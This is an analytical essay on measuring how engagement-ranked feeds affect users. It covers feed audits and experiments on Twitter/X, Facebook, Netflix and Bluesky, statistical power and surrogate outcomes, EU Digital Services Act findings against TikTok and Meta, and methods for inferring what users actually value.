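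Repair often requires less understanding than is assumed in step 5 of the argument. A platform can return to last month's version, limit how many videos play in a row or change the reply weight. If it has an acceptable measure of how users are doing, it can try reply weights of 10, 7 and 4 and keep the best one without knowing why it is best. But these repairs are imprecise. Cutting the reply weight demotes quarrels, but also a long, friendly discussion about how to fix a bicycle. To remove only one learned pattern, engineers would have to find it in the network, then run the trial again to check that nothing similar had replaced it.

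## Judging a recommender by its effects

An assessor can detect harm without examining the recommender's neural network, but what she learns depends on the comparison she makes. Taking an app away from people measures the effect of the whole app, including contact with friends, while showing them their friends' posts in chronological order measures only the effect of the ranking.

Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD), which put a mood score and a political attitude on the same scale. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 SD means the average person in one group scores higher than 69% of the other group, and a difference of 0.02 SD means they score higher than 51%.

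### An audit of Twitter

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one in a February 2023 audit of 806 users in the United States, published in a journal in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them early. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order. Because each person judged both feeds, differences between people can't explain the results.

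| Measure | Engagement-based feed relative to the chronological one (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group, meaning the opposing side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see tweets like these, all tweets | +0.06 |
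| Wish to see tweets like these, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Milli and colleagues had predicted that the engagement-based feed would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to find rankings that bring people back. Instead, readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Anger stood out much more among political tweets, whose authors expressed 0.75 SD more of it. The language model GPT-4 answered the same questions about the tweets' content, and its answers broadly matched the participants'.

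People rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than the chronological tweets, which counts against the view that engagement ranking mostly gives people things they don't want. But they rated its political tweets clearly lower than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so someone who measured only time spent would have counted the political tweets as part of the feed's success.

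The researchers then simulated a feed based on the answers. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of about twenty. These tweets were less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-based feed, and made readers happier. They were also less partisan, but almost entirely because fewer tweets came from the other side and fewer attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets by favoring the less hostile ones, hostile content fell greatly without increasing the reader's exposure to her own side.

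A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, and might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm had already influenced which accounts people followed and which tweets were worth writing, so the chronological feed is not a neutral baseline.

### Switching the ranking off and on

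In the best-known experiment on welfare, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. These users spent more time with family and friends and reported greater well-being. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised views, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended. The study shows how Facebook as a whole affected people in 2018, but it can't isolate the effect of the recommender, because users also lost access to their groups, event invitations and friends' profiles.

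During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested the effect of ranking on its own by moving a random set of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, according to results published in 2023. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change over up to three months. Related experiments that reduced reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political advertisements had no detectable effect on polarisation either.

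*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the null results. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching in either direction.

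Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made opinions on policy and current news more conservative by 0.12 SD. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on political opinions. That group was three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

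People became more likely to follow conservative activists with the algorithm on, which may explain the result, since those activists' posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. A trial that only turns an algorithm off may therefore find no effect even if the algorithm changed people when they first used it. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in unmeasured ways, such as wanting more control.

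Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty, hostility between parties or self-reported well-being. For well-being, the published estimate and p-value imply a 95% range for switching the algorithm on that runs from an improvement of about 0.04 SD to a worsening of about 0.10 SD. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out one as large as some of the political effects. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the political effects were small by the usual conventions but had emerged after only seven weeks.

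A move to the right is an effect, but it doesn't necessarily harm the person who makes it. The experiment alone can't show whether those people would endorse their new opinions on reflection.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Researchers can also leave people on the algorithmic feed and change only one feature of it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) did this on X without the company's help. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

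During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days of ordinary feeds, the researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants for a week. In one experiment, they moved flagged posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, they inserted more flagged posts, which raised exposure by 23%. The table compares each group whose feeds were changed with its own control group, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

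| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm and excitement, asked within the feed | No significant change | No significant change |

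In the final survey, people also reported how often they had felt these emotions while reading social media over the past week, and their answers showed no significant effect. A hedonist would still count each less angry minute as a gain, even if the reader later forgot it, but someone who cares about how people view their lives as a whole would see less evidence of a benefit.

Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X. The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. News reports on the *Science* version describe a small drop in use. According to The Decoder, people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, while ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

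Another project also used a browser extension to test several alternative rankings on three platforms around the 2024 election. Some rankings moved up "bridging" posts, which appeal across political divides, and one of those rankings also moved toxic posts down. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations and that social trust rose slightly. Answers to survey questions placed within the feeds showed no effects.

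In an experiment on the social network Bluesky, a diversified feed exposed people to less toxic content than an engagement-based feed did. Northwestern University (2026) reports that users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election and judged more accurately how acceptable other people found toxic posts. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. A platform that measured only those actions would have had no reason to prefer either feed, even though users enjoyed Bluesky more with the diversified one.

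### What Netflix could measure

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much viewing on Netflix depends on its recommender. All but one of them worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor. The effect is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends what people already like, so someone who watches a recommended thriller might have found it anyway.

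The researchers modelled the daily choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. In the model, the chance that a user watches a title depends on her taste, inferred from her viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends the title. To estimate the bonus, they compared users who had similar profiles in the recommender but received different recommendations. This works only if those users don't differ in anything else that affects viewing.

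They therefore checked the model against an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experimental results. They then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender.

| Replacement | Estimated change in engagement |
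|---|---|
| The kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random titles | −16% |

The engineer who was certain that people prefer Netflix's recommendations to a random selection can now cite a number, but it measures viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users. They expect higher retention to reflect greater welfare, but note that the implications for welfare depend on why recommendations increase viewing. The bonus combines different reasons, since a recommendation may tell someone that an unfamiliar film is good or may just put the film in front of her late at night.

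The estimates also leave out the search time that recommendations save, which viewing figures can't capture. If a recommendation saves someone twenty minutes of looking for a film she would have found and watched anyway, engagement doesn't change.

### How many people a trial needs

Most of the effects on people in these experiments are small, and small effects require very large trials. The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

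n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Since d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

| True difference (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 392 |
| 0.10 | 1,568 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 |

A difference in mood of 0.02 standard deviations can matter on a platform with 100 million users. Suppose mood follows a bell curve and the lowest 10% of users are in serious distress. A feed that lowers everyone's mood by 0.02 standard deviations would put about 350,000 more people in serious distress.

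Researchers need fewer participants if they measure people before the trial as well as after it. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, researchers need 36% as many participants, or about 14,100 in each group to detect an effect of 0.02 SD. That is still far more than any of the independent trials on X recruited.

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment with fewer hostile posts, the 95% range for the increase in warmth was 0.15 to 4.06 points. A trial this precise has 80% power to detect an effect of about 2.8 points. If the true effect were the 2.1 points they reported, such a trial would find a significant result only about 56% of the time, typically when chance had made the effect look larger. The parallel experiment found a similar effect in the opposite direction, which is reassuring, but the true effect could easily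 be half the size they reported.

Detecting effects within subgroups requires a much larger sample. To detect an effect of 0.02 SD among night-shift workers, a trial needs 39,200 of them in each group. If they make up 5% of users and the researchers recruit at random, each group needs 784,000 people. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample was too small to test reliably whether effects differed between kinds of people.

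An average can also hide serious harm. Suppose a feed improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations for 95% of its users and reduces it by 0.95 standard deviations for the other 5%. The gains and losses cancel, so even a trial of the whole population would find an average effect of zero. Researchers who knew in advance which users were vulnerable could detect the harm in a trial with about 20 such users in each group. Without that knowledge, they might test one subgroup after another, but 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Interviews, complaints and clinical records can help them choose which subgroups to test.

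### Effects that spread between users

An ordinary trial changes the feed for only some users, so it can miss effects that depend on many people's feeds changing at once. Suppose a platform gives 1% of its users a feed that doesn't promote quarrels. People who write provocative posts would lose very little of their audience and have no reason to stop, so the trial would measure only the effect of showing the 1% fewer of those posts. If everyone had the new feed, provocative posts might lose much of their audience, and people might write different ones. The trial would then underestimate the benefit. Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram did not cover such effects.

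A trial can also overstate the benefit of a new ranking. After the full launch, creators might learn to provoke people in ways the ranking doesn't detect, so that the benefit seen in the trial disappears. A trial may miss adversarial Goodhart effects like this because they take time to develop and need an audience large enough to be worth the creators' effort.

Researchers can capture more of these effects by assigning feeds to whole communities, such as towns or groups of users who mostly interact with one another. But people in the same community resemble each other, so each additional member adds less information. With communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01 between members' outcomes, the trial needs about eleven times as many participants as one that assigns feeds to individuals. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would take about 430,000 people in each group, and the trial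 would still miss some effects because posts travel between towns.

Deactivation trials face a similar difficulty. A student who leaves an app on her own may miss the parties her friends organise there. If the whole class left, they would organise the parties some other way, so her experience doesn't show whether the class would be better off without the app.

### Early results and late ones

Most of the experiments described here lasted between ten days and three months, but people use feeds for years. Researchers predict long-term outcomes using surrogates, early measurements that stand in for results they can't wait for. Netflix's researchers treat engagement and the diversity of viewing as good proxies for the recommender's value to the company, because other studies found that both correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention.

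Correlation with an outcome isn't enough to make a measure a reliable surrogate for it. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but that patients taking them died at a higher rate than those who weren't.

For a surrogate to predict the effect of a change reliably, two conditions have to hold. The change must affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogate, and the usual relation between the two must continue to hold after the change. The first can fail as follows. Let S be the effect of a change on the surrogate, b the usual relation between the surrogate and the long-term outcome, and U any effect the change has by another route. Then

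long-term effect = bS + U

Suppose a video service has found that each extra minute of daily viewing in the first month goes with a 0.1-point rise in the percentage of subscribers who remain after a year. It introduces autoplay, and viewing rises by 20 minutes a day. Using viewing time as a surrogate for retention, the service predicts a 2-point rise in that percentage. But autoplay also leaves people tired and annoyed with the service, which lowers retention by 3 points. The net effect is a 1-point fall, but the service would have judged autoplay a success if it had relied on an A/B test that ended after a month.

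The usual relation may also be a case of causal Goodhart, because people who love films both watch more and stay longer.

Early measures of welfare can fail in the same way. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, people felt less angry while reading a cleaner feed, but the difference did not appear when they recalled their emotions a few days later. An assessor who used lower anger while reading as a surrogate for a better year would need evidence that the two are correlated.

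After each of several changes, a platform can keep a small random group of users on the old version for a year or more, then check how well the first month's results predicted the last month's. This still takes years, and a short-term measure that predicted the long-term effects of ranking changes may not do so for autoplay.

### Testing what a recommender would have shown

The platform is best placed to run large trials because it can assign millions of users to different feeds, but it also chooses which outcomes to measure and which results to publish. Outsiders have found ways to run their own trials, but these have limitations. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to change a setting and had to take most participants' word that they had kept to it. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension that worked only on desktop, and because they couldn't access all of X's posts, they could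 add hostile posts only from other participants' feeds.

Some questions about a recommender can be answered without a trial on people. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, propose testing how recommendations would change if a user had behaved differently or if the training data had been different. They criticise audits that look only at what a system recommends. An auditor might fault an Instagram feed full of dog videos for lacking diversity, even if the user ignores everything else she is offered.

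They describe a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the training data from all users and τ is the history of one user. An auditor changes D or τ and compares the results. In one test, called reachability, she considers every history that differs from the user's real one in at most a set number of ratings, and finds the highest probability that the system would then recommend a given item:

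reachability of item k = max P(k is recommended, given history w)

where the maximum is over all permitted histories w.

Ines, a hypothetical user, says she wants documentaries but watches crime shows. She currently has a 1% chance of being recommended a particular documentary, and an audit tests how much she could raise that chance with up to five changes in her behavior. If some set of changes would raise it to 30%, she can get the documentary by behaving differently. If none would raise it above 2%, the documentary is in effect unavailable to her. The audit can show whether the recommender leaves her the choice, but not whether she would be better off watching the documentary.

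A second measure, stability, is the largest change in one user's recommendations that an auditor can cause by altering a limited number of other people's records. When stability is poor, a small organised group can manipulate what strangers see. The auditor must decide how to measure the size of a change. Akpinar and colleagues note that replacing a husky video with another dog video might count as a small change, and replacing it with a political video as a large one.

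An auditor can run these tests without knowing the network's inner workings. They require only what Akpinar and colleagues call black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. Even so, the tests are hard to run. An outsider can change τ by creating test accounts with different histories, but only someone who can retrain the system can change D. The number of possible histories is also enormous. With 1,000 ratings, there are more than eight trillion ways to choose which five to change. Efficient exact methods exist for some simple recommenders, and for others an auditor could sample changes at random and report an average.

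### The Digital Services Act in practice

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify the risks their services create and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission can therefore object that a company has not examined a risk properly, which is easier to show than an average loss of well-being across all its users.

Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026) describes how the Commission did this with TikTok. The Commission opened an investigation in February 2024 and, in preliminary findings published in February 2026, said TikTok had not properly assessed the risks of infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. Users could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools, and parental controls took time and technical knowledge to set up. The Commission suggested gradually disabling features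 such as infinite scroll, adding breaks at night and adjusting the recommender.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That would be about $11 billion for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, based on the sales of up to $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

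The Commission then opened proceedings against the online shop Shein in February 2026, partly over points and similar rewards for using the app. In July it issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, also over autoplay and infinite scroll, according to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the European Commission objected that the more someone interacts with a kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers this especially dangerous for minors and vulnerable adults. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, notes that these preliminary findings closely match two Amnesty International studies, which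 documented how the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

This kind of evidence shows harm to a minority of users better than an average does. It can establish that the feed offers dangerous material to a certain kind of user, but not how many such users there are or how much worse off they become. An auditor can also repeat the test after TikTok changes the system.

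These findings are preliminary, and companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The first fine under the act, dated to December 2025 by Computer Weekly's *European Commission: TikTok’s addictive design breaches EU law*, was against X and did not concern addictive design. "Addictive design" also still has no precise definition, as Isola (2026) points out in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*. She describes it as a combination of features, user data and algorithms that keeps people using a service for as long as possible, partly through unpredictable rewards like a slot machine's. If so, removing infinite scroll alone might accomplish little.

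Access to data has improved more in law than in practice. The detailed procedure for vetted researchers to request non-public data from very large platforms took effect in October 2025. That same month, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get even public data, and it fined X two months later, partly for a similar failure.

Even with full access to records, researchers could not assign people to different feeds. They could ask for the results of a platform's own A/B tests that bear on a systemic risk, but not for outcomes the platform never measured. TikTok could disable infinite scroll at night for a random group of users, ask them how they slept, and find out within weeks whether the change improves sleep. An outside researcher would have to recruit volunteers and find a way to change the app on their phones.

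## Asking people what they value and inferring it from behaviour

A trial that asked TikTok users how they slept could help the company decide whether to switch off infinite scroll at night, but not which of two videos to show someone first. To rank items, a platform needs an estimate of what each one is worth to each person, and it usually uses predicted engagement. Researchers have tried to replace this estimate by asking people directly, by inferring an item's hidden value from patterns in behaviour, and by using psychology to infer the state of mind behind people's behaviour.

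### What makes a measure valid

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. A reading test has little construct validity if pupils can score well by always picking the longest answer. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) takes five kinds of evidence for validity from the standard handbook on educational and psychological testing and applies them to recommenders.

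- Content: the signals should cover the whole concept. Clicks alone can't capture what people value.
- Thought processes: people should act for the reasons the designer assumes. Twitter users sometimes marked a tweet as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation.
- Internal structure: the signals should relate to one another as expected. A reply should be better evidence of value than a click.
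- Relations with other measures: the measure should predict, for example, what people say they value in a survey.
- Consequences: if more users complain or leave once the platform ranks by the measure, the designer has a reason to revise it.

Engagement is a poor measure of well-being. Docherty and Biega (2022) argue in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* that the same pattern of use can accompany a gain for one person and harm to another. One woman might spend three hours a night on drawing lessons while she recovers from an operation, and another might spend the same three hours putting off sleep. So high engagement isn't sufficient for well-being, and it isn't necessary either, since someone can use an app for five minutes a week and get everything she wants from it.

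Docherty and Biega test engagement data against a questionnaire for internet addiction, a diagnosis that researchers still dispute. The questionnaire has eight questions, and a diagnosis requires five positive answers. Only two of the eight symptoms are likely to appear in a platform's records: needing more and more time online to feel satisfied, and trying repeatedly to cut back without success. The others include lying to relatives about internet use and feeling restless without it. A platform that detected both recorded symptoms would still be three answers short of a diagnosis. It would also make mistakes, because someone who disappears for two weeks and then returns may have failed to quit or may have been travelling without a reliable connection.

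A platform could fill these gaps by collecting more data on people's relationships, moods and work. Docherty and Biega don't endorse this, because it would be invasive and give platforms more power over users. They also point out that heavy use is sometimes a way of coping with problems that began elsewhere. A game that locked out its heaviest players might take away a lonely man's comfort without making him any less lonely.

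### Asking about a video

A platform can also ask people what they value by putting a short question in the feed after a video, but asking after every video would drive people away. It therefore collects a small set of answers and trains a model to predict them from what it knows about the person, the video and how the person interacted with it. The model can estimate the answers of people the platform never asked, and the platform can add these estimates to its ranking formula as another weighted term.

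Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model for Facebook's short videos that was trained on user surveys. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that users answer the question "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. Lakhani's marketing trade article, *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (2026), reports that the older signals identified what users wanted to see with 48.3% precision and the new model with 63.2%. If "precision" has its usual meaning here, users would rate about 63 of every 100 videos that the model picks as good matches as good matches themselves.

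According to Meta's own results, the model surfaces more niche, high-quality videos and raises engagement, retention and satisfaction. Because engagement and satisfaction both rose, the results don't show what Meta would do if it had to choose between them.

Meta lists sparse data and bias among the difficulties of surveying users. Bias is the bigger problem, because the people who answer may not be typical. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 randomly chosen users, half of whom are happy with their feed. If 3% of the happy users and 1% of the unhappy ones answer, the platform gets 150 happy answers and 50 unhappy ones, and concludes that 75% of its users are happy. Surveying a million users would give the same wrong figure, because choosing users at random doesn't make them equally likely to reply.

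People may also flatter themselves. Ines, who says she wants documentaries and watches crime shows, might give a documentary 5 because she would like to be someone who enjoys it. If people inflate only the ratings of worthy videos, the order of the videos changes, which wouldn't happen if everyone inflated every rating by one point. Satisfaction can also rise without the feed improving. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users may be more satisfied when they get controls that have no effect on the feed.

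Even if everyone answered honestly, their answers would cover only the question asked. Someone with an eating disorder, for example, may truthfully say that a video about extreme dieting matches their interests perfectly. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender that can infer such a disorder should withhold the videos someone asks for, a question that the person's ratings cannot settle.

Answers also depend on whether a platform asks about single clips or the whole evening. Marta, who plans to watch for an hour and stops at midnight, might truthfully rate sixty clips at 4 or 5 and still say the next morning that the evening was a waste. Asking about the whole evening comes closer to her interests, but the platform can't tell from one bad rating which of the sixty clips to change, or whether the clips were the problem at all. It would need many more answers to learn which evenings go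 badly.

### Hidden value and an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt, who all worked for or advised Twitter, tried to infer what users value from behaviour that the platform already recorded. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values a tweet and 0 if not. They aim to calculate P(V = 1 | behaviour), the probability that the user values the tweet given everything she did with it, and to rank tweets by that probability.

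Connecting V, whether a user values a tweet, to the data requires one signal whose meaning is assumed, called the anchor, A. The Twitter study used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody taps it on a tweet she values, so P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. Identifying the rest of the relationship between V and behaviour takes three further assumptions. The anchor must carry information about value whatever else the user has done. It must come last, so that no other behaviour depends on it. And once a user has tapped the button, her earlier behaviour towards the tweet must reveal nothing more about whether she values it.

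In an invented example, Twitter notifies people about 10,000 tweets, and we assume that they value half of them. They tap "See less often" on 500 tweets, all among the 5,000 they don't value, so each tap represents ten unvalued tweets. If 200 of the 10,000 tweets drew a reply, and users also tapped the button on 4 of those, then about 40 of the 200 were unvalued and about 160, or 80%, were valued. Using the button as an anchor lets us estimate how often people value the tweets they reply to, without asking them about any tweet.

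The same calculation fails for opened notifications. Suppose people opened 1,500 and tapped the button on 200 of them. If they tap it on one in ten tweets they don't value, 200 taps would imply 2,000 unvalued tweets, which is more than they opened. The calculation assumes one tap rate for everything, but people often open a notification to find out what it is before they reject it, so opened notifications need a separate rate.

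Milli, Belli and Hardt estimate how many unvalued tweets each tap stands for by using notifications that Twitter sent at random, which they assume users did not value. If people open 10% of the random notifications, they presumably also open 10% of the 5,000 unvalued ones in the main set, or 500. The other 1,000 opened notifications were valued. The 200 taps therefore fall among 500 opened but unvalued tweets, a rate of 40%, so each tap stands for only 2.5 of them.

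| What the user did | Tweets | Taps on "See less often" | Share valued, with one tap rate | Share valued, with a separate rate for opened notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the notification | 1,500 | 200 | −33% (impossible) | 67% |
| Followed a link | 600 | 40 | 33% | 83% |
| Replied | 200 | 4 | 80% | 95% |

Three days of real Twitter data gave a similar result. Including the connection between opening and tapping raised the model's estimated probability of value from 0.32 to 0.84 after a user followed a link, and from 0.57 to 0.93 after a reply. In the full model, a long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) if the user had come in through the notification, but much weaker evidence (0.64) if she had clicked on it while already in the app. A weighted sum of separate signals can't represent this difference.

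The assumption that users value half the tweets affects the percentages in the last column but not their order. If users valued only 40%, every percentage would fall and the order would stay the same. The comparison with random notifications is more worrying, and Milli, Belli and Hardt themselves advise care with it. If Twitter's algorithm had learned to pick tweets with teasing first lines, people would open more of its notifications, and the model would count the extra openings as value, so the correction would bring back the bias the model was built to remove.

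The choice of anchor also limits what "value" can mean. Marta doesn't tap "See less often" on the clip that keeps her up, because at that moment she wants to see more. By this measure, she values it. The model can distinguish tweets people reject from those they accept, but it can't identify acceptance they later regret. Milli, Belli and Hardt tested only the model's internal structure. They recommended comparing it with survey answers and watching what happens when a platform ranks by it, but did neither in the study.

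### Working back from behaviour

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that data on behaviour are more like sonar than video. Sonar records only the time a pulse of sound takes to return, and turning that time into a distance requires physics. They call a task an inversion problem if its goal is to infer a mental state that the data don't record, and think most uses of behavioural data are of this kind.

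In one thought experiment, a "smart" pantry watches what its owner eats and restocks to match. The owner finishes any bag of Doritos he opens, so he keeps only a few small bags to limit how much he eats. The pantry tracks what he eats but not his wish to limit it, so it orders bigger bags.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also report an audit of Facebook. For white users in the United States, the Feed ranked posts by black friends lower than posts by white friends, and the reverse was true for black users. In India, Hindu users saw posts by Muslim friends much lower down. These gaps remained after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the posts. When asked, users said they valued posts from both groups about equally.

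The proposed explanation is that people scroll and click automatically, and that automatic behaviour favours their own group. Two findings support this. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, didn't show the same bias, and time pressure seemed to increase the bias in a laboratory version of a recommender. Using psychology, the researchers identified a distortion that would have looked like a preference from the click data alone.

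Correcting such a distortion requires more than knowing that it exists. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues suggest comparing behaviours that are automatic to different degrees, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. In a toy model, an article has a value v and an impulsive pull t. Out of every 100 people who see it,

clicks = 2v + 4t

readers who finish = 2v + kt

where k is the effect of impulse on finishing. Two equations are enough to solve for v and t, provided somebody knows k.

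| | Clicks | Finish | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 21 | 12 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Article B | 12 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Psychologists can say with confidence that clicking is more impulsive than finishing, but that is consistent with both values of k. Article A is better if k is 1, and article B is better if k is 2. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that the field mostly describes the direction of effects rather than their size, and that formal methods for solving inversion problems do not yet exist. In 2025, Ludwig and colleagues still listed precise, computable theories of behaviour among the things researchers need to build.

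The platform could estimate the missing number, k, by surveying a small sample of users about what they really valued, then apply the estimate to people it never asked. If fifty-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and young athletes don't mind, the pantry can treat the two groups differently without questioning every owner. This works only while the link between group and regret stays the same.

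A partial solution can also be useful. Early search engines learned from clicks, but people click on whatever is near the top. Eye-tracking studies measured this bias, so engineers could correct for it even though they understood little else about what searchers were thinking. A recommender that can't distinguish between videos someone likes and videos they merely can't resist might at least record that uncertainty and stop showing them more and more of the same kind.

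### Choices that survive a reframing

All of these methods are meant to identify what people would choose on reflection, so a way to recognise a considered choice would help. Ludwig and colleagues suggest a test of decision stability, which they call imperfect. An assessor gives a small random sample of users new information, suggestions and ways of seeing the decision, and checks whether they change their minds. If they don't, she has some reason to think the choice was considered.

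The test works well on the classic mistake of letting money already spent affect a decision. Students imagined running an airline that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar can't detect, when a rival launched a better and cheaper one. 85% said they would spend the last million on their own plane. When other students faced the same decision without hearing about the $9 million, most said they wouldn't. The $9 million was gone whatever they decided, so a choice that depends on mentioning it is unlikely to be well considered.

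The test can only reveal mistakes that one of its messages would correct, so it misses stubborn ones. A man who is certain that he can predict roulette numbers will want to see betting videos however the app describes them. Even correct information won't change his mind, because he has an answer to every warning. Tom, who has never connected his late viewing with his bad sleep, might well change his mind if one of the messages mentioned sleep, but the assessor has to think of including it.

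Testing whether a person's choice stays the same under different descriptions may miss addiction. A heavy user who wants the next video at ten at night, however the choice is described, will pass if the assessor asks only at that hour. If he accepts a lock on the app when she offers it at noon, his choice was not stable, so the assessor should vary the time of asking as well as the wording. Someone who refuses the lock at every hour, knows what he gives up for the habit and has no wish to stop would still pass. Whether the habit is bad for him depends on the standard of real interests, which reframing the choice cannot settle.

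Some people also fail the test without having made a mistake. If Ines is evenly torn between a film about glaciers and a crime show, a small change in wording may decide which she picks, as the layout of the counter did for the perfectly rational diner in the cafeteria example. A persuasive message can also lead someone to abandon a good decision.

Checking whether a choice stays the same when the options are reframed still gives some evidence of whether it was considered or a mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 choices are considered and 200 are mistakes, and that 90% of the considered choices and half of the mistakes stay the same. Of the 820 unchanged choices, 720 (88%) are considered, so an unchanged choice is somewhat more likely than average to be considered. Of the 180 changed choices, 100 (56%) are mistakes. A changed choice therefore deserves a closer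 look, though it is nearly as likely to be considered as mistaken.

### Training on ideals

Some researchers have built recommenders without first settling what a considered choice is. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tailored one kind of recommender to people's actual preferences and another to the preferences they would ideally have. In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideal preferences drew somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off and were more likely to say their time was well spent.

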